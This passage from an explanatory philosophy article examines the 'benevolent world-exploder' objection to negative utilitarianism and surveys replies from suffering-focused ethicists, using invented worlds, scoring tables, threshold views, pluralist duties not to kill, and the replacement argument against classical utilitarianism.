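# How suffering-focused ethicists answer the benevolent world-exploder objection

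## What is the world-exploder objection, and which views is it aimed at?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge acts by their effects on well-being. In classical utilitarianism, the right act is the one that maximises happiness minus suffering, with equal weight on each. Negative utilitarianism gives more weight to suffering, and in its simplest form the only duty is to minimise suffering. It is one kind of suffering-focused ethics, which includes any moral view that gives special priority to reducing suffering, whether or not other things also matter.

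The best-known argument against negative utilitarianism is that it would oblige anyone who could painlessly destroy the world to do so. Philosophers also call this the world destruction argument or the elimination argument. It entered English-language philosophy as a reply to Karl Popper.

### Popper's claim about suffering

In the endnotes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) proposed replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", or more fully "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He argued that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical, and that promoting happiness is "much less urgent" than helping people who suffer.

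Popper wanted governments to reform one institution at a time, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he needed the principle to decide which problems should come first. People agree more readily that poverty, war and disease are evils than they agree about what would make everyone happy. A government that tries to maximise happiness is also likely to impose its own idea of happiness on its citizens, and Popper feared that this would lead to a benevolent dictatorship. He also had a moral reason. A person who suffers makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well.

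Popper listed the principle with two others: tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant, and a fight against tyranny that relies on laws and institutions more than on the kindness of rulers. Readers disagree about how widely he meant the principle about suffering to apply. The philosopher Toby Ord reports that Popper later told his critics that the unpleasant conclusion would follow if "Minimise suffering" were a criterion of right action, but that he had never meant it as one. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord takes this to mean that Popper was offering a rule of thumb for public policy and not for individual conduct. Magnus Vinding, a defender of suffering-focused ethics, calls that a misreading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), and points out that Popper elsewhere described the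 fight against suffering as a duty. Popper's original note partly supports both readings. He introduced his three principles as principles of ethics, but then recommended the formula about suffering as one principle "of public policy", acknowledging that it was not the only one. Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian.

### Smart's ruler

The objection appeared in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page note in the journal *Mind*. Smart treated Popper's formula as a complete moral theory and tested it on an example he called fanciful, "though unfortunately much less so than it might have seemed in earlier times".

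1. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.
2. If the ruler leaves it unused, the people now alive are certain to suffer at least a little before they die in the natural course of events.
3. Using the weapon is therefore bound to reduce suffering.
4. If the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering, the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. But using it would be wicked, so the theory is wrong.

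The second step requires only that there would be some future suffering, even a single toothache. Suppose that the people now alive would experience suffering *s* and happiness *h* if they lived on. If the weapon is used, both amounts are zero. The negative utilitarian compares zero with *s*, and since *s* is greater than zero, judges it better to use the weapon, however large *h* may be. The classical utilitarian compares zero with *h* − *s*, and so has a reason to spare everyone as long as their happiness exceeds their suffering. Smart gave the utilitarian explanation that the act is wicked because it destroys a great many lives that are likely to contain enjoyment.

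The third step depends more on how he set up the story. The weapon cannot fail, nobody suffers from fear beforehand, and no later suffering replaces the suffering it prevents. Philosophers often simplify their examples like this, though much of the later debate is about what happens without these simplifications.

Smart argued that negative utilitarianism also has trouble with individual killings, because it implies that a painless killing benefits the victim. Grief for the victim would be irrational, and the state could deal with the threat to public order by issuing licences for murder. Even a slightly painful killing would benefit most people, because the toothache and illness ahead of them will outweigh the brief pain of a dagger in the back. Smart concluded that negative utilitarianism is unconvincing wherever cutting life short is at stake.

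Smart uses the phrase "benevolent world-exploder", which gave the objection its name, only in his last long paragraph. There he admits that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, since someone who blows up the world might well count as intolerant or tyrannical. He gives two answers. First, he argues that tolerance and resistance to tyranny need no separate place in the theory, because they are justified by the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, and there is no long run after the explosion. Second, he argues that if they do stand as separate principles, they will conflict with the principle about suffering, and anyone who takes that principle seriously should let it override them.

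The second answer is weak because a person can take a principle very seriously without letting it override every other, and Popper gave no sign that he would have let this one justify mass killing. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, later conceded much of this in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), where he wrote that charity should prevent us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense. The argument therefore counts more against a theory that his brother extracted from Popper than against anything Popper held.

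*The World Destruction Argument* (Knutsson 2019) reports that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the point in Swedish in 1955, before Smart. Hedenius was arguing against his own view, since he judged acts by their consequences and believed that no amount of good could counterbalance certain evils. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who pressed the objection again in 1995, also described themselves as members of the negative utilitarian family. The objection has therefore come from sympathisers examining their own position as well as from opponents.

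### Why killing matters to the objection

People often confuse the world-exploder objection with the more general complaint that negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight. The general complaint doesn't require a case in which anyone is killed. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding quote a case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka in which we can create either a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, or nothing. The strong negative utilitarian must choose nothing, which Hurka finds absurd, but this choice has no victims because the happy people never exist.

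Defenders of the world-exploder objection have emphasized the victims of the destruction. Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)", because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. This goes further than Smart's main example, which stipulates a painless weapon, although the remark about the dagger already points the same way. It also requires the extra factual premise that violent destruction would cause less suffering than it prevents. Knutsson observes that such phrases make the negative utilitarian look like "a dangerous fanatic", and he thinks much of the case against the theory has rested on them for about six decades.

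The distinction affects what would count as an answer. If destroying the world is wrong because of the happiness it would prevent, the theory weighs happiness against suffering incorrectly, and giving happiness more weight might repair it. Smart and Ord both explain the wrongness mainly in this way. If destroying the world is wrong because it kills people against their will, changing the weights would not help, and any theory that judges acts purely by their results, including classical utilitarianism, may face a similar objection. Most people who recoil from the ruler's weapon probably do so for both reasons. David Heyd, whom Knutsson counts among the argument's supporters, mentioned only collective suicide and people ceasing to have children, and emptying the world in those ways seems much less obviously wrong.

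### Two test cases

Knutsson separates two versions of the objection, and the replies do not fare equally well against both.

In the first case, Elimination, someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and the world is otherwise as it is now. How people react to this case depends partly on how bad they think the present world is. Knutsson, who counts farmed and wild animals as well as humans, thinks sentient beings as a whole fare terribly. Ord thinks the average human life contains a fair amount of positive well-being. So they could disagree about Elimination without disagreeing about any moral principle.

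In the second case, Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering if it continued, perhaps only one brief, mild pain. Someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. If minimising suffering is the only duty, that person should do so, even to prevent a single pinprick. Knutsson takes the case from David Pearce, himself a suffering-focused philosopher.

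### The range of suffering-focused views

Smart aimed at one theory, but several others share its concern with suffering. Ord sorts the negative utilitarian ones by the weight they give to happiness:

- In strong negative utilitarianism, which Ord calls absolute, the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, and happiness counts for nothing.
- In lexical negative utilitarianism, happiness counts only as a tie-breaker between outcomes with equal suffering. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.
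- In lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity, such as prolonged torture, while happiness can outweigh milder suffering.
- In weak negative utilitarianism, happiness and suffering both count, but suffering counts for more. One might, for instance, require ten units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering.

All four theories rank outcomes and hold that the right act is whichever one leads to the best outcome. Pluralist views drop that rule and treat reducing suffering as one basic moral consideration among others, which may include a duty not to kill or a right to run one's own life. Some pluralists treat such a duty as a side-constraint, a rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would produce a better outcome. Popper's three principles, read at face value, look more like a pluralist view than like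 any of the four theories.

The objection most clearly targets strong negative utilitarianism, but Knutsson and Vinding complain that critics direct it at far more views than it fits. For example, the belief that nothing has positive value is a claim about which outcomes are better, and it doesn't by itself imply anything about what people may do. Someone could hold it and also believe that destroying things is always wrong. To derive a duty to kill from a ranking of outcomes, the critic also needs the premise that we must always bring about the best available outcome.

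### Three kinds of reply

One way for a defender of suffering-focused ethics to resist Smart's argument is to change the theory so that minimising suffering is no longer the whole of morality. The revised theory might give happiness some weight of its own, or include a right or prohibition that rules out killing. Vinding notes in his critique that philosophers have often combined a special concern for suffering with values that would forbid any attempt to destroy the world.

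Another response is to grant that using such a weapon would be right if it existed and worked exactly as Smart describes. Defenders who give this response then argue that the conclusion is less terrible than it sounds, or that rival theories have consequences at least as bad. Knutsson's paper largely compares negative and classical utilitarianism in this way.

The remaining reply is that the conclusion does not follow in practice. No real person has Smart's weapon, and a real attempt to end the world could fail, cause enormous suffering on the way, or leave something worse behind. Some utilitarians add that people who want good results should develop a firm disposition against killing, because those who calculate case by case will tend to do harm.

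The last two replies are compatible, since someone can admit that the ruler in the story should use the weapon and still oppose every actual plan to destroy the world. A pluralist who accepts an absolute duty not to kill needs neither reply, because the duty would hold even if the weapon were real and certain to work.

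## Do milder or mixed suffering-focused views avoid the conclusion?

Some revisions of negative utilitarianism would always forbid Smart's ruler from using the weapon, while others would forbid it only in some worlds.

### Two invented worlds

Suppose someone can end a world instantly and painlessly, and that ending it scores 0. One world is a paradise with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of mild pain. The other is a mixed world, a crude stand-in for our own, with 1,000 units of happiness and 300 units of suffering, 50 of them as bad as torture. Assume for now that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

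A weak negative utilitarian scores each world as happiness minus *k* times suffering, where *k* is the weight on suffering relative to happiness. Setting *k* at 1 gives classical utilitarianism. The threshold view in this example weighs happiness and suffering equally until the suffering reaches the level of torture.

| View | Paradise | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (*k* = 1) | 999: keep | 700: keep |
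| Weak, *k* = 2 | 998: keep | 400: keep |
| Weak, *k* = 5 | 995: keep | −500: end |
| Lexical threshold | keep | end |
| Lexical | end | end |
| Strong | end | end |

Weak negative utilitarian views only change how much suffering would justify ending the world. If suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness, a weak negative utilitarian would end a world with 1,000 units of happiness once its suffering exceeded 1,000 divided by *k*, which is 500 units when *k* is 2 and 200 when *k* is 5. The paradise is safe unless *k* is above 1,000. No choice of *k* protects every world, and even a classical utilitarian would end a world with 1,000 units of happiness if it had more than 1,000 units of suffering.

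The threshold view avoids the conclusion in the paradise case because a mild pain never reaches the threshold. It favors ending the mixed world because of the 50 units of torture, however much happiness there is. If the mixed world had a million units of happiness, the weak view with *k* = 5 would give it a score of 998,500 and favor keeping it, while the threshold view would still favor ending it. If it had its original amount of happiness but all 300 units of suffering were mild, the threshold view would favor keeping it and the weak view with *k* = 5 would favor ending it.

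In *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) writes that he does not know whether he holds a pure, threshold or negative-leaning view, and that the choice hardly matters because all three have roughly the same practical conclusions. That may be right about where to send donations, but it is less helpful here because the objection is about imaginary cases in which the views reach different conclusions.

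### Can suffering count for more?

Ord doubts that weak views make sense. Happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit, and he can think of only two ways to put them on one scale. If the scale measures moral importance, a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If the scale measures contribution to a person's own well-being, the view can require what is worse for everyone. Ord imagines that we all want to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. With *k* = 5, this exchange scores 10 − 25 = −15, so the view would require us to prevent it even though everyone would gain.

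The mixed world has the same problem. If its happiness and suffering are spread evenly over a hundred people, each person has 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Measured by the person's own well-being, each life is worth living, at +7. But with *k* = 5 each life scores −5, so the weak negative utilitarian would end a world in which every person is better off alive.

Knutsson (2016), in a reply to Ord, argues that finding a common scale is just as much a problem for classical utilitarians, who also have to subtract suffering from happiness. He then describes two positions that avoid the second charge. One is that suffering is worse *for the person* than an equal amount of happiness is good for that person, with amounts measured psychologically, for example by counting just noticeable differences. On this view, a life that scores −5 is bad for the person living it, and ending it makes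 nobody worse off. The other is that there is no such thing as value for an individual, only facts about minds and judgements about what we should do.

Knutsson also thinks that Ord's everyday examples are poor. People may not suffer at the gym, and if they do, they avoid worse health later. He suggests a cleaner case, in which someone is paid to be made ill in a medical trial and spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it seems reasonable to advise against this. These replies keep the weak view coherent, but they are less effective against the world-exploder objection. If the hundred people all insist that their lives are good, a defender who takes Knutsson's first position has to tell them that they are mistaken and treat that as part of the reason for ending their world.

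### Where would a threshold lie?

Ord uses a continuity argument against threshold views. He imagines a long series of sufferings from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, then a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks and, by reducing the number of people, only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. Some amount of happiness, say a happy year, outweighs a pinprick. So unless happiness stops adding value at some point, enough of it outweighs the agony too. A threshold theorist who rejects this conclusion must accept a sudden jump somewhere, whether between two nearly identical intensities, between *n* and *n* + 1 pinpricks, or at a limit on the value of happiness.

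Knutsson answers that the line need not be sharp, just as some people are bald and others aren't, although no single hair makes the difference. He adds that a threshold theorist can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains without calling it "infinitely" worse. He also describes a view on which the value of happiness has a ceiling. If happiness can never be worth more than 1 million units, it can outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but never 2 million.

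Adding the ceiling is risky, though, because it brings back the paradise case on a larger scale. A million and one copies of the paradise would contain slightly more than a million units of mild pain, which happiness capped at a million could not outweigh. Someone who holds the capped view would end all those paradises together but would keep any one of them if it existed by itself.

In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) sets the threshold by consent. The test is whether a "person-moment", meaning someone at a particular moment of suffering, would agree to go on suffering for the sake of what later moments will gain. Happiness can outweigh the suffering if the answer is yes throughout, but not if the person would press "Stop" at any point. Tomasik thinks this also answers Ord, since the jump comes where a sufferer's answer changes. The test does give a reason for drawing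 the line there, but it doesn't remove the jump, because two people in almost equal pain may fall on opposite sides.

In a later article on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers someone who agrees to a ten-minute ordeal for a reward and endorses the bargain for nine and a half minutes, but spends the worst half-minute wishing they had never agreed. The strict consent view rejects this bargain. In another of his cases, it opposes creating a hundred people of whom ninety-nine would be glad to exist and one would not. But Tomasik sees nothing wrong with Ord's exchange of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness if people endorse it all the way through.

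He admits to several difficulties:

- A person who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no selfish reason to consent to it, so even a pinprick might cross the threshold. Tomasik suggests imagining that the sufferer will go on to live through all the world's pleasures and pains, but concedes that this isn't an entirely coherent thing to imagine.
- Someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. A mirror-image theory could then give absolute priority to pleasure. Tomasik rejects that theory because his intuitions go the other way, and offers no further argument.
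- Babies and most animals cannot reflect on whether their lives as a whole are worth a present pain.

Despite its name, the strict consent-based view does not protect people who want to live. It settles every conflict in favour of those who wish they did not exist, so one person-moment in unbearable agony counts for more than everyone else's wish to continue. Tomasik thinks that nearly everybody has brief moments of wishing not to exist, which on the strict view would make almost every human life bad overall. He finds that too strict, and is drawn to a weaker version in which such moments count for much more than moments of gladness but do not always outweigh them. Like other weak views, this version has a break-even point.

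### An argument that leads to a threshold

Despite these problems, Andreas Mogensen shows in *The weight of suffering* (2022) that a threshold view follows from principles that many people accept without any special concern for suffering. His version applies to whole lives and holds that some are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many good lives we add at the same time.

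He starts from two main premises. First, some number *m* of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. Second, adding any number of good lives makes things worse overall if enough bad lives are added with them, even if each bad life is only mildly bad. He also assumes that any two populations can be ranked (completeness), that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity), and that the ranking does not depend on people whom the choice does not affect (separability).

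The proof first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number *j* of mildly bad lives. Adding the same lives to both sides and repeating the step would then show that *m* tortured lives are at least as good as *m* × *j* mildly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. By the second premise, any number of happy lives would be a bad addition to the world if they came with enough mildly bad lives, say *n*. One tortured life is worse than those *n* lives, so the happy lives cannot make up for it either.

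Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion. He is more interested in what it costs to avoid it:

- **Give up transitivity.** Mogensen cannot take this option seriously.
- **Give up separability.** The value of having children could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.
- **Give up completeness.** This seems plausible to him, but it achieves little. The other principles still imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of good. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, and one tortured life in every billion billion of those would make ten billion.
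- **Give up the first premise.** The natural alternative is to hold that ten billion lives of unbroken agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Someone who denies that as well has to give up completeness, and must still accept that the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse if the future held enough tortured lives.
- **Give up the second premise.** Some lives would then be so good that they justify any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.

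The last option does most to keep the mixed world in existence. Mogensen illustrates it with a theory that scores every life separately on deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and on trivial goods, and compares the deep scores first. Lives that are only slightly bad have a deep score of zero, so no number of them cancels an excellent life. This could matter a great deal, because many animals may have slightly bad lives, and farmers keep about 20 billion chickens at any one time and there are far more wild animals. Critics of negative utilitarianism may like the result, but they have to accept that the excellent lives would justify creating trillions of lives that are not worth living.

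Mogensen regards the apparent support for extinction as the greatest drawback of the threshold view, and mentions two ways to reduce it. One is to set the threshold at a life so wretched that we are unsure whether anyone will ever live it, though he grants that such versions may be only theoretical curiosities. The other is to point out that the conclusion is only a ranking of populations, which does not by itself determine what anyone should do.

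### Does killing everyone frustrate anyone?

Another revision changes what the theory minimises. Negative preference utilitarians want to minimise frustrated preferences, and most people strongly prefer to go on living. According to the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, an online guide to these views, destroying the world would therefore be a great evil, justified only if it prevented a greater one.

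Arrhenius and Bykvist made two criticisms of this reply. The first is that a frustrated preference may need someone who has it, and nobody is left after the explosion. According to the FAQ, past preferences still count, or an early death leaves more of a person's life-goals unfulfilled. Oddly, if past preferences count, we might have to send an ancient people's remains to the moon because they wanted this. The FAQ argues that such wishes would rarely survive better information, and accepts the consequence if they did.

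Their second criticism is harder to answer. Even if the explosion frustrates everyone now alive, it also prevents all the frustrations of future people, which may add up to more. The FAQ concedes that ending the world would then be better in theory. It adds that future frustrations might not add up to more, for instance if lives improve enough, and that any view on which something is bad implies that some imaginable futures are worse than extinction. This is true, but the preference view still has a break-even point of its own, which a long-lasting paradise could eventually cross even if each new person had only one trivial disappointment.

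In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) proposes a theory based on two needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and treats frustrating either as equally bad. He tests it on a Big Red Button that, like the ruler's weapon, would make humanity vanish in an instant. In Häyry's theory, humanity may accept its own suffering and carry on, and people who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. When meeting one party's needs would frustrate another's, a "deferral clause", which Häyry acknowledges is a side-constraint, suspends the verdict until a wider ethical inquiry takes place.

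The clause seems to be the main reason the view avoids the conclusion. Häyry writes that the longer humanity lasts, the more frustrated autonomy there will be, so someone who simply minimised frustrated autonomy would still have a reason to press the button. It is also unclear how humanity can accept suffering on behalf of children who do not exist yet, an objection Häyry raises against would-be parents.

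Karim Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, objects that the reform is unnecessary. He thinks suffering already includes the distress of losing control over one's life, and that a violation of autonomy matters only if a conscious being notices it. On his view, if a machine destroyed the Earth in a thousandth of a second, nobody would notice, so nobody would be harmed. Akerma accepts that this makes a murder during a robbery worse than the instant destruction of humanity, and calls the result "grotesquely counterintuitive". He would not press the button, partly because he fears it might fail. His argument works only if unnoticed events cannot harm us, which most people who fear a painless death in their sleep would deny.

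### Adding a duty not to kill

Pluralists give up the table's assumption that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Jamie Mayerfeld, a political theorist who defends a strong duty to relieve suffering, distinguishes wishing that the world had never existed from destroying the life that now exists. Parents may likewise believe that it would have been better if a child with a terrible disease had never been born, without believing that anyone may kill the child.

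Clark Wolf applies the idea to policy. According to Knutsson, Wolf thinks population choices should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation. Wolf also holds that there is a duty not to kill and that policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. These constraints rule out what Smart's ruler does in both invented worlds, whatever the scores. They do not rule out the population dying out because everyone freely decides against having children, and Wolf's principle might even favour that.

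Jonathan Leighton's "negative utilitarianism plus" keeps the prevention of extreme suffering as its central aim, while the "plus" makes room for deep human intuitions, including the desires to exist and to thrive. How well this answers Smart depends on whether those intuitions generate moral duties. If they do, Leighton's view is a form of pluralism. If they are only a concession to human psychology, a ruler who lacked them would still have a reason to use the weapon.

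People had reasons to believe in a duty not to kill long before anyone discussed world-exploders, so pluralists need not be adding it only to escape the objection, as critics may suspect. The duty explains why a doctor may not kill one patient to save five with the organs, and it also rules out Smart's painless murders. Ord thinks that theories of this kind fit many of our intuitions better than negative utilitarianism does, although he does not accept them. But Knutsson describes a pluralist who values well-being, beauty and courage, and who could still be obliged to replace everyone with happier beings in a more beautiful world. A pluralist view therefore avoids the conclusion only if it includes a principle that protects the people who already exist.

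The duty not to kill may also weaken the case for a threshold. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and many readers feel that no happiness could make up for it. Mogensen thinks they are reacting to the wrong of using the child. When he imagines a child suffering in a distant country whom nobody is using, he no longer has the reaction. Mayerfeld, discussing a similar case from William James, reports that he still does. Pluralists who side with Mogensen can keep their duty not to kill, but they lose one of the more vivid reasons to believe that happiness cannot outweigh extreme suffering.

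Another difficulty is that enough suffering might override the duty. Suppose the duty counts as much against ending a world as 1,000 units of suffering count in favor, and happiness counts for nothing. The ruler would then spare both invented worlds but end a world with 1,500 units of suffering. We could make the duty stronger as the number of victims rises, but ending the world would also prevent the suffering of future generations, who may vastly outnumber the victims.

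An absolute duty not to kill has no such limit, so its defenders must refuse to kill even when the alternative is a world of endless torture. They can soften this by treating the duty as a right that its holders may waive, so that people in agony may ask for death. But waivers don't help in the mixed world, where some would give anything for their suffering to end and most want to go on living. An absolutist has to protect the majority however many others are tortured. A pluralist who finds that intolerable has to name the number of tortured people at which the ruler may use the weapon.

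## Is the conclusion a reason to prefer a rival theory?

Some defenders of suffering-focused ethics accept that Smart's ruler should use the weapon, but deny that this is a reason to abandon their view.

### Vinding's button

In his 2020 book on suffering-focused ethics, Vinding grants that his views could in theory make it right to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life, if the alternative were for life to go on with the extreme suffering it contains. He adds that pressing a button that removed the extreme suffering and left everyone alive could be even better. That depends on what else has value, which his principles leave open. Those principles are about extreme suffering, so they don't commit him to ending a paradise to prevent one mild pain.

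Vinding doubts that the conclusion is absurd. Some beings are in such agony that they care more about ending it than about anything else, and he asks whether we could confidently dismiss their judgement if we had to watch whoever is suffering most right now. He also asks whether we would press a button that created a world containing such suffering. If we would refuse, or seriously hesitate, he thinks we should also hesitate to call it absurd to prefer that our world end painlessly.

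In a footnote, he claims that if declining to create a world is not obviously absurd, we should be slower to call ending one absurd. He does not claim that the two are morally equivalent.

The test of having to watch the worst-off person is one-sided, since we could just as well have to watch someone who loves their life and is about to lose it. The question about creating a world is more useful. People who would not create our world presumably think that its happiness doesn't make up for its suffering, so they can't object to Vinding's first button because of the happiness it would prevent. They can still object that it kills people, because destroying existing lives may be very different from never creating them, as Mayerfeld suggests.

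People's answers also depend on which world they imagine creating. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell thinks utopia is clearly better than a void, and that any adequate moral theory must recognise this. Many people who hesitate to create our world would gladly create a paradise in which someone gets a pinprick. So for strong negative utilitarians, Vinding's question makes Elimination easier to defend but Paradise with Suffering harder.

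### The reversal test

Teo Ajantaival (2022) treats ending a world and declining to create it as equivalent. He defends what he calls minimalist theories of value, which hold that an outcome is better the less it contains of something bad, such as suffering, and that no amount of anything else can make up for it. He suspects that people recoil from ending the world partly because they favor whatever already exists and judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act.

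To correct for status quo bias, Ajantaival uses a reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Suppose Bob opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it. If he would also oppose taking it away from patients who already had it, he is probably just attached to the status quo. Ajantaival applies the test to a world that someone could end at noon. He asks whether we would create, at noon, a copy of everything that would happen in that world from then on. If we wouldn't, he thinks we have no good reason to let the original continue.

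The two choices are equivalent only on certain assumptions:

- Only outcomes matter morally, so it makes no difference whether we cause something or allow it.
- Only experiences affect how well someone's life goes.
- How good or bad an experience is does not depend on the rest of the life it belongs to.

Ajantaival also stipulates that the person choosing is outside the world, and that its inhabitants are isolated from one another, as if each were in a separate simulation. He concludes that a minimalist who judges only by outcomes should end a near-perfect paradise before its one small problem occurs. He adds that we shouldn't call ending this world "killing" or a "violation of autonomy" unless we also use those words for declining to create someone. He left that remark out when he revised the essay in 2024.

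Someone who thinks killing wrongs its victims will reject the first assumption. At noon the existing world contains people with plans and a claim not to be killed, while the copy has nobody yet. What happens after noon may be the same in both cases, but only one has victims. To call this difference a bias, we must already believe that killing is wrong only because of its effects on experience.

The test also has little force against critics who do accept its assumptions. A classical utilitarian who would spare our world because its happiness exceeds its suffering would create a copy of it for the same reason. The test challenges only people who would keep a world they wouldn't create, and many of them can explain the difference by saying that killing is wrong.

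### The replacement argument

Knutsson compares negative utilitarianism with classical utilitarianism, which many of its critics prefer. He takes the central idea from the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who in 1984 described a "Replacement Argument" against utilitarians. According to this argument, utilitarians apparently cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived replace them. Knutsson writes that academics have barely mentioned the argument since, though they still cite the world-exploder objection.

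He gives two versions. In Suboptimal Earth, someone could kill all humans, or all sentient beings on the planet, and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world has become a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with other beings. In both cases, total well-being would rise, perhaps only slightly, and classical utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

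Suppose the choice is between these outcomes:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian ranks killing and replacing everyone first, leaving everyone alive second, and killing everyone without replacement last. A strong negative utilitarian reverses this ranking. If all three options are available, both theories require killing everyone. If the only choice is between leaving everyone alive and replacing them, only the classical utilitarian has a duty to kill.

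Switching to weak negative utilitarianism may not avoid the problem either. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, the view favors leaving everyone alive, which scores 20, while the other two options score 0. But if the replacements had only 60 units of suffering, replacing everyone would score 80, and the view would favor that instead. Knutsson expects the same problem for prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

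J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are inevitably, or at least mostly, more miserable than happy. Knutsson answers that a classical utilitarian need not be nearly that pessimistic. In the table, the people now alive have two and a half times as much happiness as suffering, but the classical utilitarian would still kill them to make room for others.

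Smart might have replied that replacing a world isn't the same as exploding it. But his condition is too strong even for an explosion with no replacement. If ninety people each have a net well-being of +1 and ten each have −20, the total is −110, so a classical utilitarian would end their world even though nine out of ten people are more happy than miserable.

### Is it worse to kill for happiness?

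Knutsson thinks the conclusions of classical utilitarianism are more objectionable than those of negative utilitarianism, mainly because he considers killing to prevent something bad one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill members of the public, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Creating new beings with more happiness does not seem to him nearly enough to justify killing.

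This is plausible as a comparison of motives, but his examples differ from what the ruler does. The injured animal is spared its own pain, and the officer shoots the person causing the danger. Most of the ruler's victims threaten nobody and want to live. A closer comparison would be killing a healthy bystander so that strangers suffer less, and most people condemn that too.

Knutsson also argues that the loss of what now exists on Earth would not be great. He cites the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who each estimated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood gave caged laying hens −8 and chickens raised for meat 3, while Shields gave them −7 and −8. Even if the lower scores are right and wild animals fare just as badly, this does little to favor negative utilitarianism over classical utilitarianism.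 If life on Earth contains more suffering than happiness and will continue to, classical utilitarians also have a reason to end it.

A classical utilitarian could instead present replacement as attractive. Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson counts among the supporters of the world-exploder objection, has written warmly about wiser and happier successors replacing humanity, eventually including blissful robots spread across space. But Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind, and a species that chooses to be replaced raises few of the worries that killing everyone does. Classical utilitarians might also say that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations.

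His last argument is that there is no positive well-being to lose. He reports that he has never detected an experience of his own that was better than neutral, and that he mainly felt relief after major accomplishments. When other people say they have had such experiences, he thinks the disagreement is partly about how to label them, and he is unsure what more anyone could say. This argument will make negative utilitarianism look less plausible to readers who are confident that they have been happy.

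Suboptimal Paradise also causes a problem for negative utilitarians that Knutsson does not discuss. On his definition, an act is right if no alternative would lead to less suffering. The paradise contains no suffering, so painlessly killing everyone in it is no worse than leaving them alone, and the theory permits it even for no reason. A classical utilitarian would at least require the killer to replace them. Lexical negative utilitarians can use happiness to break the tie, but they would then have to kill everyone whenever slightly happier beings could take their place without any suffering.

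### How far the comparison goes

Knutsson thinks the world-exploder objection is not a good reason for people who already want some form of utilitarianism to choose the classical version over the negative one. He doesn't defend negative utilitarianism against theories that forbid killing outright, such as pluralist views that include an absolute duty not to kill. Someone who finds it monstrous to kill everyone for the sake of a better total may conclude that both versions share this fault and are false.

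The comparison also focuses on killing, and Knutsson sets aside the more general complaint that negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight. Even if both theories permit killing too readily, and equally so, a classical utilitarian can still prefer the classical theory on the grounds that only negative utilitarianism treats an enormous amount of happiness as worth nothing.

Ajantaival answers this complaint by imagining a world full of knowledge, accomplishments and relationships, in which nobody ever feels pleasure or pain. Any theory that counts only experiences implies that it would be better to end this world painlessly than to add the tiniest pain to it. Classical utilitarians who count only pleasure and pain therefore also disregard things that most people value. They reply that such things matter because of how they make people feel. Negative utilitarians can similarly reply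 that happiness matters because it often prevents or relieves suffering.

### Intense bliss with a hellish end

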